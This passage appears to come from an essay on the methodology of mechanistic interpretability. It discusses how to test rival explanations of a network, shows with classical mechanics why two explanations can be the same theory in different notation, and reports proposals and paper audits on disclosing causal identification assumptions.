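If two explanations lead to the same action with the same result in every case that matters, we cannot choose between them by usefulness, and we do not need to. If they predict different results for some action, taking that action tests them. Usefulness is therefore best used to decide which differences are worth testing. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the required precision varies by task. Finding the group of directions that together carry a concept may be enough to steer a model towards that concept, but editing a single piece of knowledge requires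 finding the individual variable.

Even a useful explanation should be checked against a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scan found apparent responses to photographs of people. A benchmark of usefulness can produce equally meaningless successes if researchers do not compare the result with what the same method achieves on a randomised network.

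### One theory in two notations

Pluralists accept several explanations of one system, usually because each answers a different question or gives a different level of detail. It is harder to accept two that answer the same question at the same level. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which Méloux and colleagues treat as such a pair, show why the line between rivals and rewordings can be hard to draw. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at position x, the two versions are:

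| | Lagrangian | Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|
| Second variable | velocity v | momentum p |
| Starting function | ½mv² − ½kx² | p²/2m + ½kx² |
| Resulting equations | m × acceleration = −kx | velocity = p/m; rate of change of p = −kx |

If we substitute p = mv, the Hamiltonian equations become the Lagrangian one. The same substitution translates interventions, since setting the velocity to 2 is the same as setting the momentum to 2m. It seems fair to call the two formulations one theory in two notations.

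In some systems, momentum depends on position as well as mass and velocity. Suppose p = v + x, and an object is at position 1 with velocity 2, so its momentum is 3. If we move it to position 2 and hold its velocity fixed, the velocity is still 2, but if we hold its momentum fixed instead, the velocity becomes 1. Describing the object by position and velocity is equivalent to describing it by position and momentum when we set both variables, but the two descriptions give different results when we change only position.

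Mechanistic explanations have the same ambiguity. Sun and Toneva point out that if we change a variable's coordinates and adjust the functions that use it, we get a different causal model that is just as faithful. In hierarchical equality, for example, we could replace right equality with "agreement", which is true when left and right equality have the same value. This loses no information, and the output is the value of agreement. However, reversing left equality alone reverses the output only in the original algorithm, because agreement stays fixed in the new one.

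Suppose a layer uses two coordinates, each +1 or −1, to store whether the left pair is equal and whether the right pair is equal. The product of the coordinates then shows whether the two values agree. A rotation cannot isolate this product, so if we allow only rotations, the original algorithm passes its tests and the new one fails. If we also allow non-linear maps, one of them can isolate the product, and both algorithms pass. Whether the algorithms are different explanations or the same explanation written in two ways therefore depends on which maps we allow. There is a good case for excluding maps that do part of the network's computation, as the non-linear map does here by multiplying the coordinates.

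When several explanations pass the same tests, researchers can still report what they have in common. In one of the small XOR networks, for example, all the formulas that passed were built from the same two variables or their negations, which is a substantial finding even if nobody can choose between the formulas. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that pass instead of picking one arbitrarily.

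### Stating the assumptions

The set of survivors depends on what the researcher assumed. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose that papers should:

1. say in the abstract whether they claim a cause or only an association
2. name the strategy that identifies the cause, if they claim one
3. list the assumptions behind it in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each
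4. test each core assumption, show how the conclusions would change without it, or say what finding would count against it
5. discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

The example to follow is econometrics, where researchers still argue about causal claims but expect the assumptions to be explicit. Lin and Liu's main point is that a validation score measures what changed after an intervention, while an identification assumption justifies attributing that change to a particular mechanism. For the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification, the assumptions would include that the circuit contains every route that contributes to the behaviour and that patching does not activate other routes.

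Lin and Liu audited two samples of papers. For the first, one person coded ten papers and searched their main texts. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five papers used a validation score as support for causal claims without separating validation from identification, and three more did so in part. The remaining two separated the two, and both were mainly about how interpretability methods fail.

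In the second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers, seeing only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. Again, neither found a dedicated section, but this adds almost nothing to the first audit's result because they could hardly have found a section in the main text. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements, between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers used validation scores in place of identification. The coders gave the same rating for the disclosure of assumptions on only 57% of papers, not far above chance.

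The first audit is better evidence, but Lin and Liu chose its ten papers by hand and say the sample cannot establish how common the problem is. Even if a random sample of ten papers had contained no such section, up to 26% of all papers could still have one, at the 95% confidence level.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. That result depends on giving verbs such as "encodes" a causal meaning that the papers' writers may not have intended.

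Lin and Liu acknowledge that the new sections could turn into boilerplate, and want reviewers to check that each assumption has substance. Disclosing assumptions would not settle which explanation is right, but it would give other researchers something to test. For example, Chen and colleagues' second circuit in GPT-2 refutes the claim that no other circuit can do the task by itself, but not the weaker claim that the first circuit can do the task, which is compatible with any number of other circuits.
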